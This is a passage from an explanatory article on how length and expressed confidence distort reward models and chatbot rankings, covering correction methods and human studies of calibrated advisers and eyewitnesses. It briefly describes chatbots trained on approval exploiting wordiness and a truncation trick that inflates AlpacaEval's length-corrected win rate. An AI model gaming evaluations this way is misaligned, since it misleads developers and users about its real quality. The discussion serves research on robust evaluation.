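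One test of the double-rewrite method measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. Typos were added only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added.

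In another test they treated a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a review is positive, as a reward model. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, until all the long reviews were positive and all the short ones negative. Simply comparing the scores of long and short reviews then suggested that length had a large effect. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero throughout, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero.

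On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also looked at a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several of an earlier model's biases, including one towards length. The improvement on length was smaller than the simple comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

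For length, though, the first assumption is doubtful. Rewriters tend to add substance when they lengthen an answer and remove some when they shorten it. In one published example, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives mentions smaller form factors, and the longer version begins to explain what this means. Suppose GPT-4o turned A into B and then back into A. The first approver would score the two rewrites 14 and 8, so the method would report the total effect of 6 instead of the direct effect of 2 that it was meant to measure.

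Reber and colleagues look for unwanted changes by checking whether the second rewrite restores the original scores. Here it would restore them perfectly, so the check would miss the problem. Their validation doesn't cover it either. GPT-4o corrected typos in both directions of rewriting, and a sentiment classifier's score shouldn't depend on how many useful points a review makes. If reward models do score the added substance higher, the estimates for length are too high, and the direct effect is even smaller than Reber and colleagues report.

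The wording of the instruction also partly defines the attribute, because a request to be "more helpful" leads to different rewrites from a request to be more helpful by adding relevant information. Some attributes make no sense for some answers. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to look for such cases, but they concede that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective. They also found that adding an attribute to answers without it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it, so a single average may describe neither effect.

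### Training a reward model to ignore length

Developers can also try to build invariance into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CausalRM. An ordinary reward model condenses the question and answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. CausalRM derives two shorter lists from the long one and computes the score only from the first, which has 128 numbers. The second, which has 512, is meant to collect irrelevant features such as length.

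Training encourages this division in several ways. The first list is trained to predict which answer people chose, but a penalty limits how much information it can carry. A separate scorer is trained to predict the same choices from the second list, while the rest of the model is trained to make that scorer fail. Another component is trained to rebuild the original long list from the two short ones, which discourages the model from discarding information.

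To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and calculated each group's average score. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two rival methods, even though their developers specify length as the unwanted feature in advance. Without the adversarial scorer, CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13. CausalRM was also more accurate than a standard reward model. It scored the preferred answer higher in 70.1% of pairs on problems like those in its training data, compared with 67.9% for the standard model, and in 85.6% on less familiar problems, compared with 83.0%.

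A reward model's scores could also stay steady across lengths because the model responds to very little in the answer. To check for this, Yang and colleagues replaced the final result in correct solutions with a wrong one and changed nothing else. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases and the standard model in 65.0%. These are proper counterfactual pairs, but they test how the models respond to correctness, which is a reason to approve an answer, rather than to framing.

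The length result, by contrast, comes from comparing different answers, and scores that are flat on average across lengths aren't necessarily invariant to length. Suppose that every extra hundred words usually brings a quarter of a needed point. The second approver would give the same average score at every length, because the half point she adds for content cancels the half point she takes off for time, but she would still prefer A to C. Length would have no direct effect on an approver who counted only needed points, but her average scores would rise with length because longer answers would contain more needed points. A flat line is easier to defend in mathematics, where the preferred answers are correct solutions and a longer correct solution isn't usually worth more or less than a shorter one.

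CausalRM doesn't require developers to name the irrelevant features. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since developers can't foresee everything a chatbot might exploit. But the method has to learn which features are relevant from raters' recorded choices. If raters often chose padded answers, length helps to predict their choices, and training encourages the model to keep length among the features that determine the score. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant factors can be recovered under certain conditions. One condition is that spurious features make no difference to the recorded verdict once the relevant ones are fixed. This condition doesn't hold for a rater who likes padding.

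One of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the method may work better than this argument implies. They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training conversations. In the test data, they added it to both equally often. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower for the standard model but only 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. CausalRM therefore relied very little on the opening, even though it had predicted the raters' choices during training. However, a fixed phrase is probably easier to isolate than length, which they tested only on mathematics.

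### Features that are only partly informative

CausalRM rests on the assumption that relevant factors can be separated from spurious ones. Lamparth and colleagues give this distinction an exact form. They start with a set of answers and a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, politeness and hedging. Let $x$ be the question and $R$ the true quality of an answer. Feature $i$ is **spurious** if the expected quality

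$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K]$$

stays the same whatever the value of $\phi_i$. In other words, take answers to the same question that agree on every other feature on the list. If the long ones are no better on average than the short ones, length is spurious. Otherwise it is "structurally relevant". In causal terms, a spurious feature affects quality only through other features on the list, if at all.

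Whether length counts as relevant or spurious depends on which features are on the list, even when the answers and their quality stay the same. Suppose quality is twice the number of needed points, and most long answers are like B. If the list includes the number of points, length is spurious, because A and C are equally good. If the list leaves it out, length is relevant, because long answers are better on average and nothing else on the list explains why. Whether an effect is direct also depends on the list, since adding a feature through which the effect operates can make it indirect.

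The definition also requires that each feature can vary alone. For nearly every answer in the set, there must be another possible answer that differs in that feature and matches the first in all the others. If the other features already determine an answer's length, for example, learning the length adds no information, so the definition counts length as spurious even when it matters.

Lamparth and colleagues show how easily this requirement fails with just two features, length and the number of exclamation marks. A tester can usually make an answer longer without changing the number of exclamation marks, but an answer of fixed length has room for only so many. Bullet points and headers raise the same problem, as does the number of needed points an answer makes, since five separate points won't fit in five words. The requirement holds better for features such as confidence or sycophancy, which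 a tester can record as a yes or no, or as one number for the whole answer.

Length is also hard to classify, even when it can vary on its own. A long answer may be more comprehensive, which makes it better, but it may also be long because the chatbot is unsure and hedges, or because of how it agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that length is neither a pure proxy for quality nor a pure cause of it. However, their definition has only two classes and counts length as relevant if any part of it matters, so padding is classed with useful detail. They accept that their method will miss some problems as a result, and they describe the two classes as a summary of a continuum. Separating the useful part of a feature from the rest would take experiments, trusted judgments of quality or further assumptions.

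Developers usually correct a reward model for length before such a separation has been made. Lamparth and colleagues point out that targeting a feature for correction amounts to declaring it spurious. For a reader with time to spare, that judgment is right about the 200 words that C adds to A but wrong about the 200 that B adds.

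## Length

Length is easy to count, so approvers and testers often use it in place of properties that are harder to measure. An answer is thorough to the extent that it contains what the reader needs. Its information density is the amount of information it contains relative to its length. Padding is words the reader doesn't need. Fit is how well the answer's length and content suit the request.

Suppose a beginner asks how to roast a chicken and needs eight facts, such as the oven temperature and where to put the thermometer. Here are three answers that contain all eight.

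| Answer | Words | Needed facts | Other facts | Facts per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe | 160 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Wordy recipe | 320 | 8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Recipe with history | 320 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

All three recipes are equally thorough, and the two longer ones each contain 160 words of padding. Density reveals the padding in the wordy recipe but not in the recipe with history, because the history of chicken farming is information, even though the beginner doesn't need it. A recipe can also be too dense. If the eight facts were squeezed into 40 words, the beginner might not be able to follow them.

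Now suppose an experienced cook has a chicken in the oven and asks how hot the middle should get. The right answer is "74 °C (165 °F)". All three recipes contain that number, but she would have to search for it, so none of them fits her request. Because the beginner needs a long answer and the cook needs a short one, an approver who always prefers the same length will be wrong about one of them.

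### How much of the improvement was length

Chatbots tended to write longer answers after training on approval, and for some time researchers largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training method. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward scores came from length. One experiment used WebGPT, a collection of human choices between answers to general questions. Training on a reward model built from these choices raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the average score by 0.82. When answers from before and after training were compared at similar lengths, within about 20 tokens of each other, the score rose by only 0.02, or 2% of the total gain. In the same comparison, the share of the gain that remained was 53% for technical questions and 27% for general conversation.

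They also tried training without a reward model, using a formula that looked only at length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly the target length $L$ scores 1, and one that is 10% too long or too short scores 0.9. On the WebGPT questions, language models standing in for human raters preferred the answers of a model trained on this score to the original model's 56% of the time. With training on the real reward model, the figure was 58%.

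The reward model may have taught the chatbot more than to write longer answers, because even training that rewarded only length seems to have improved the answers in other ways, at least in these raters' judgment. Singhal and colleagues had the original model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the answers from training on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. If the raters had simply liked length, the longer answers should have done better. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to be more descriptive because a separate penalty kept it close to its original way of writing.

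### Length and information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) argues that longer answers win mainly because they usually contain more information. The paper divides an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whatever makes an approver accept an answer regardless of its length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured with conditional entropy, a statistic that tends to grow as a text becomes more varied but not when it merely repeats itself.

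To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the same requests under different instructions and then compare each answer with its ordinary one. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4 judged the new answers to be as good as the ordinary ones. In the copy-paste condition, they repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of trivial and unrelated details also did much worse than the ordinary ones. The win rate was 16% with instructions to be concise and 66% with instructions to be detailed. Among human raters, who all worked in the technology industry and knew language models well, the rates were similar, at 11% and 62%.

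GPT-4 therefore responded to more than length. A weaker judge, Llama3-8B, gave the tripled answers a much higher win rate, so length alone can still work as framing for some approvers.

None of this shows that more information makes an answer better. Conditional entropy doesn't distinguish facts the reader needs from other facts, so the recipe with history could have a higher information mass than the plain recipe. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the answers full of unrelated details had about the same information mass as the ordinary answers, so they must have lost because they were less desirable.

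Their results for very long answers raise another problem. They had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared each set with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The last set had the most information but did worse than the set before it. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers are less desirable, for example because they are less consistent, but they define desirability as independent of length. If they are right about the cause, the two parts of quality are not as separate as their definitions require. Or readers, and models that imitate them, may eventually have enough information.

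How much an answer needs to say depends on the request. In one example, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The question was simple, and most of the long answer was a general discussion of context and tone.

Length can also mislead people about whether an answer is correct. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make those answers more accurate. In Brunswik's terms, people gave weight to a cue that had no validity. Length is framing when a person is judging accuracy, though she might still have good reason to prefer the longer explanation if she wanted to understand the subject.

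### Correcting a ranking for length

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots automatically. Each chatbot answers 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the chatbot's answer. A developer could raise this figure just by asking the chatbot for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate is 50% by definition, but it rose to 64.3% when GPT-4 Turbo was told to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

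Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, designed a correction to estimate what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. It works in four steps:

1. Record GPT-4 Turbo's verdict on each of the chatbot's answers and how much longer or shorter than the baseline's the answer is.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the verdicts from the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request.
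3. Set the difference in length to zero and use the formula to predict the verdicts again.
4. Average the new predictions.

In slightly simplified notation, the log-odds that the chatbot's answer wins are

$$\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma.$$

The number $\theta$ is the chatbot's general lead over the baseline, and $d$ is how much longer its answer is. Dividing $d$ by $s$, the standard deviation of these length differences, puts them on a common scale. The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the effect of extra length levels off. How strongly length affects verdicts on this chatbot is given by $\phi$. The last term allows for the difficulty of the request, $\gamma$, and how much that difficulty matters for this chatbot, $\psi$.

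Suppose a chatbot is as good as the baseline, so that $\theta$ is 0, and difficulty has no effect. If $\phi$ is 1 and one of the chatbot's answers is a standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, and the answer has a 68% probability of winning. If it is two standard deviations longer, the probability rises only to 72%. Setting the length difference to zero returns it to 50%.

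With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied much less with the instructions, from 41.9% when told to be concise to 51.6% when told to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. For the 38 chatbots in both rankings, the correction raised the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.07. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers moved up 20 places, while several open models that had learned from approval and gave long answers moved down eight.

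Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard for such a correction, because its voters may also respond to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, developed a correction for the website's own ranking, which LMSYS (2024), the group behind the website, announced in August 2024. It is called style control. They add four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, one each for length, headers, bold text and lists. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots and $l_A$ and $l_B$ the lengths of their answers, the log-odds that A wins are

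$$(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma\,\frac{l_A - l_B}{l_A + l_B} + \text{(three formatting terms)}.$$

Li and colleagues divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. They found that length had a larger effect on votes than any of the formatting features. When they controlled for length and the three formatting features together, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading chatbots of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

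Arena, as the website is now called, still publishes its leaderboards for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models from October 2026. Publishing both versions lets Arena avoid deciding whether style should count, but readers choosing a chatbot still have to decide which version to trust. Arena's *sentiment control* extends the method to how positive an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

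### Earned length

Both corrections can underrate a good answer, because some of the effect they remove as due to length may come from useful content. Li and colleagues accept that length may correlate with quality, for example when a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step.

Hu and colleagues offer some evidence of this. They compared the win rates of GPT-4's answers when judged by human raters, by GPT-4, and by GPT-4 with the AlpacaEval correction.

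| Instruction | Human raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved GPT-4's verdicts away from the human ones in every row. In the last row, it turned a clear win over the ordinary answers into a narrow loss.

Defenders of the correction can fairly reply that it isn't supposed to reproduce human choices, and that if the raters gave too much weight to length, a good correction should disagree with them. But the main evidence that the correction improves AlpacaEval is that the corrected scores agree more closely with Chatbot Arena, where the voters are also human. Defenders can't cite that agreement as evidence while dismissing disagreement with human raters as the raters' mistake, unless they have an independent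 way to tell which human preferences are sound.

The two results may be compatible. Chatbots may differ in how much they write partly because some developers trained theirs on scores that rewarded length. A single chatbot that is told to be detailed probably adds more content. If so, correcting for length would help more when comparing chatbots than when comparing instructions. Neither study tested this explanation.

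Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length. Their version of AlpacaEval, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compares every answer with a reference from its own band. The win rates from GPT-4's judgments were then within about one percentage point of those from human judgments. But this method doesn't test whether an answer was the right length. If a chatbot gives an experienced cook 900 words on roasting chicken, AdapAlpaca compares them with another answer of about 900 words, so the excess doesn't count against the chatbot.

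### Chatbots that always write at length

AlpacaEval's correction also needs both relatively long and relatively short answers from each chatbot. If a chatbot's answers are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, we can't tell from the verdicts whether it wins because its answers are good or because they are wordy. Xu and colleagues proved that this difficulty applies to length in general. It matters most for the wordiest chatbots, which most need the correction.

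If the lengths vary a little, the formula gives a result, but only by extrapolating how GPT-4 Turbo would judge short answers from a chatbot that has never written any.

A cheat can exploit this formula. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The formula attributed the resulting losses to shortness and predicted that the chatbot would do well at equal length, so its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. To counter the cheat, they added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the formula attributes wins and losses to the chatbot first and to length only afterwards. This reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. The penalty also affects an honest but consistently wordy chatbot. Since the data don't separate its quality from its length, the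 formula tends to treat its advantage as quality and leave it uncorrected.

Another proposed method averages a chatbot's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. Dubois and colleagues note that this average becomes unstable when a chatbot has few longer answers or few shorter ones. The same cheat raised the win rate under this method by 40.8 percentage points.

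Arena's style control depends less on how much any one chatbot's answers vary, because it estimates a single effect of length from the votes on all chatbots. This assumes that the same relative difference in length affects votes equally for every chatbot and every question. But extra length should count in an answer's favor for the beginner and against it for the cook, so a single average effect gives too small a bonus to the long answer the beginner needs and too large a bonus to a long answer for the cook.

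### Letting the request decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that length has a legitimate influence on approval and that the size of this influence should depend on the request. Their reward model, ALBM, computes three numbers. From the request and the answer together it computes a quality score $q$ and a length score $l$, and from the request alone it computes a weight $w$. The total score is

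$$q(\text{request}, \text{answer}) + w(\text{request}) \times l(\text{request}, \text{answer}).$$

Training penalizes the model when its quality score rises or falls with length, and when its length score doesn't follow length closely. The weight has no such target. The model learns it from raters' choices, because a suitable weight helps predict which answer they preferred. In principle, the model could give the beginner's request a high weight and the cook's a weight near zero or negative.

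On WebGPT, Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two earlier corrections. One correction balances the training data so that the longer answer is no more likely to win than the shorter one. The other, ODIN, also computes separate scores for quality and length, but then discards the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
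|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two earlier corrections made the reward model less accurate overall. They improved accuracy when people had chosen the shorter answer, but reduced it more when people had chosen the longer one. Singhal and colleagues had seen a larger drop, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing, when they balanced the same kind of data. ALBM avoided the drop, and its scores had almost no overall correlation with length.

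Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs for the last two columns by whether the longer or the shorter answer won, though they describe the columns as errors on "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries, which suggests two kinds of request. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors in one column and only errors in the other, whatever the requests were. The columns show how much each model favors length, but not whether ALBM can recognize which requests call for a long answer.

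Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They took answers from Reddit communities about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. In each community, they lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's reliance on length varied between communities, and this variation followed the human ratings more closely than ODIN's or the uncorrected model's did. This suggests that the weight adapts. But a community whose ratings rise with length may want thorough answers, or it may be easily impressed by long ones, and ALBM would learn to reward length in both cases. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the influence of length depends on the request than that this influence is legitimate.

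ALBM was more accurate than both earlier corrections in all five settings that Bu and colleagues tried, which differed in their data or underlying model. It was more accurate than the uncorrected reward model in only two of them. In the other three, correcting for length still reduced accuracy somewhat, though less than the earlier corrections had.

Bu and colleagues then trained chatbots with these reward models. The chatbot trained with ALBM wrote answers that were 13% shorter than those of the chatbot trained without a correction. GPT-4o rated the shorter answers better in 37% of comparisons, worse in 28% and tied in the rest. A GPT-4o bias toward longer answers can't easily explain this result, because it would have favored the uncorrected chatbot.

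Because the weight depends only on the request, the wordy recipe, the recipe with history, and an equally long recipe with twice as many useful facts would all receive about the same bonus for length. Any real difference in their scores would have to come from the quality score.

### Pairs that separate length from content

Developers could instead train the reward model on pairs of answers that show the difference between length and content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses two kinds: pairs with the same content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. The wordy and plain recipes would be a pair of the first kind, and the wordy recipe and the recipe with history would be a pair of the second.

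Ordinary data contain few such pairs, so Kim and colleagues have a language model write them. To vary content at a fixed length, the model removes details, elaborates, swaps one piece of information for another or rewrites figurative language as literal description. Kim and colleagues sort answers into five length bands, from very short to very long, and treat answers in the same band as equally long. Two answers have the same content if they mean the same thing, even if they differ in tone, repetition or structure.

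First, the language model writes the variants. Kim and colleagues then look for pairs in which changing an answer's length but not its content reverses the reward model's preference, which indicates that the reward model was relying on length. Finally, they retrain the reward model with selected variants. When both answers in a training pair are about equally long, the reward model can't use length to predict the winner, so it has to learn from other differences. Kim and colleagues report that the retrained reward model was less biased towards length and that a chatbot trained with it wrote more concisely.

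The same-content pairs measure something close to the direct effect of length and are a better diagnosis than a simple correlation between length and scores. The method still assumes that a language model can change length without changing content, which Reber and colleagues found difficult in practice. It also assumes that a preference between equally long answers reflects the quality of their content, but one might be preferred because it sounds more confident or has neater formatting.

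A reward model trained only on pairs of equal length also couldn't learn the drawbacks of length. It might give the plain and wordy recipes the same score, even though the wordy one takes twice as long to read.

### Reward models that penalize length too much

Efforts to remove a preference for long answers can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then wrote a wordier version of each correct solution, raising the average to 477 words.

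A reward model should score a correct solution above an incorrect one. Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models did so when the correct solution was concise and when it was wordy. The two rates would be equal if length made no difference, but they differed significantly for all five models. Which version gave the higher rate depended on the model.

An older reward model, based on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than guessing when it compared the concise correct solutions with the incorrect ones. It picked the correct solutions much more often when they were wordy, so it was apparently rewarding the extra words. Several newer reward models, by contrast, were more likely to prefer an incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that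 such efforts can create a bias against long answers.

This is a change from the ten reward models that Hu and colleagues examined, which all scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest on average, its ordinary answers lower and its concise answers lowest. The two experiments measure different things. Hu and colleagues' detailed answers contained more information, so some of the higher scores could have been deserved. Fein and colleagues compared solutions with the same result, and most of the extra words in the longer ones were probably unnecessary.

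Fein and colleagues' experiment avoids much of the dispute about how much length should count. A small penalty for a solution that takes 477 words instead of 171 would be reasonable, because a student has more to read. But hardly any student would accept a wrong answer to save about 300 words, so the tester only has to decide that the penalty should not be large enough to put a wrong answer above a right one. A small model wrote the wordy solutions, though, and if it sometimes introduced mistakes or made the reasoning harder to follow, some of the lower scores from the newer reward models were justified.

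This advantage depends on having a clear right answer. A beginner choosing between two recipes, one slightly more thorough but much longer, has to weigh thoroughness against time, and neither always takes priority.

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them, by changing the internal list of numbers, $h$, from which each model computes its score. They averaged these lists for the wordy correct solutions, did the same for the concise ones and took the difference between the averages. After scaling it to a length of 1, they had a direction $p$ that stands for wordiness. They then removed whatever part of $h$ lies in that direction:

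$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If $h$ were (3, 4) and $p$ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The operation narrowed the gap between wordy and concise solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones, both for the model that rewarded length and for those that penalized it.

The repair aims to make a reward model treat wordy and concise solutions equally, so it may also make the model less able to mark down padding. On math problems, this matters little compared with preferring wrong answers. It would matter more for a chatbot whose users often need a quick answer, like the cook with a chicken already in the oven.

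## Confidence

A tourist asks a man at a bus stop when the last bus leaves. He is guessing, but he says "Definitely 11:40," and he turns out to be right. His expressed confidence was high, his actual certainty was low, and his answer was correct. We can't tell from one answer whether he is well calibrated, because calibration is measured across many answers. If only half of the things he calls definite turn out to be true, he is badly calibrated, even though he was right about the bus.

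A chatbot expresses confidence with phrases such as "90% sure" or "I think". This expressed confidence can differ from the chatbot's nearest equivalent to certainty, which is the probability the language model assigns to the words of its answer.

Confidence is in one respect easier to test than length, because a confident tone implies that the answer is right, and a tester can check how often confident answers are right.

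### Confidence that follows correctness

Suppose three chatbots answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. With every answer, they state how likely it is to be correct.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Well calibrated? | Higher for right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 70 of 100 | No | No |
| Always 70% | 70 of 100 | Yes | No |
| 90% on half, 50% on the rest | 45 of 50 and 25 of 50 | Yes | Yes |

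The chatbot that always says 90% gives its user no reason to trust one answer more than another, because its right and wrong answers come with the same number. The chatbot that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, which helps a user decide whether to rely on it at all, but not which answers to check. Only the third chatbot's confidence is a reason to prefer one answer over another. A user who acts only on its 90% answers will be right nine times in ten.

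Confidence has cue validity only if it tends to be higher when the answer is right. A chatbot that varied its tone at random would sound more thoughtful than one that always said it was 90% sure, but its tone would be no more informative.

### Confident advisers and witnesses

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, and the other was extreme and overconfident. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct calls.

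In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also influenced how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made. This is a more serious problem than a preference for confident people, because knowing an adviser's track record ought to correct that preference.

The heuristic has limits. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless something suggests that the matter is certain. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. The chatbot that says 90% or 50% is less confident on average, and varies its confidence more, than the one that always says 90%.

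People also penalize a confident speaker whom they have seen make a mistake, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions she got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did.

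In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses, one confident and one not, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and found the uncertain witness more credible.

This reversal makes sense. If one person is right 95% of the time when she says she is sure, and another only 70%, a confident mistake is six times as likely to come from the second. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that she is right until they learn how well her confidence matches her accuracy, and then judge whether she was justified in believing what she said. This ability seems to develop with age. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments in which adults discredited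 badly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not.

However, the participants in Tenney and colleagues' experiments knew about the mistake. Someone who rates chatbot answers usually sees one or two answers from a source she can't identify, and nobody tells her later whether they were right, so she has little to go on except how confident they sound.

### Eyewitnesses

At a trial in 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, and the jury convicted him. DNA evidence cleared him after he had spent more than ten years in prison. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes her first identification, from a set of photographs. She hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and her confidence grew. Years later,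 she remembered having been completely sure from the start.

Thompson was as certain at the trial as she sounded, but by then much of her certainty came from what the police had told her.

Cases like this have made courts suspicious of confident witnesses. New Jersey adopted instructions telling jurors that an eyewitness's confidence is generally an unreliable guide to accuracy. Wixted and Wells think this is right about confidence in court but wrong about confidence at a properly run first lineup. Such a lineup meets five conditions:

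1. It contains only one suspect, among "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent.
2. The suspect does not stand out.
3. The police warn the witness that the offender may not be there.
4. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect.
5. The witness states her confidence immediately.

They reanalyzed 15 experiments designed to meet these conditions, all using a 100-point confidence scale. Participants watched a staged crime, usually on video, and then tried to identify the culprit. Witnesses who chose the suspect with confidence of 0 to 20 were right 63.7% of the time. Those with confidence of 90 to 100 were right 97.1% of the time, and at least 94.2% of the time in every experiment. Choosing at random would typically have given 50%, because about half the lineups contained the culprit.

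Real lineups give similar results, though the evidence is less direct because nobody knows for certain who is guilty. In a study of 348 Houston police lineups, highly confident witnesses chose the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so the 17 filler choices suggest that about three of the 72 suspect choices were of an innocent person. That would make about 96% of the suspect identifications correct.

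Confidence is a much poorer guide to accuracy when the lineup is unfair. In one experiment, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups but 80% of the time when the suspect stood out. In another, the innocent suspect's photo was a digitally altered photo of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time.

Feedback such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation and that of accurate witnesses by less, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Wixted and Wells note that researchers have not yet measured in detail how much less accurate confident identifications are when the procedure has a fault other than an unfair lineup.

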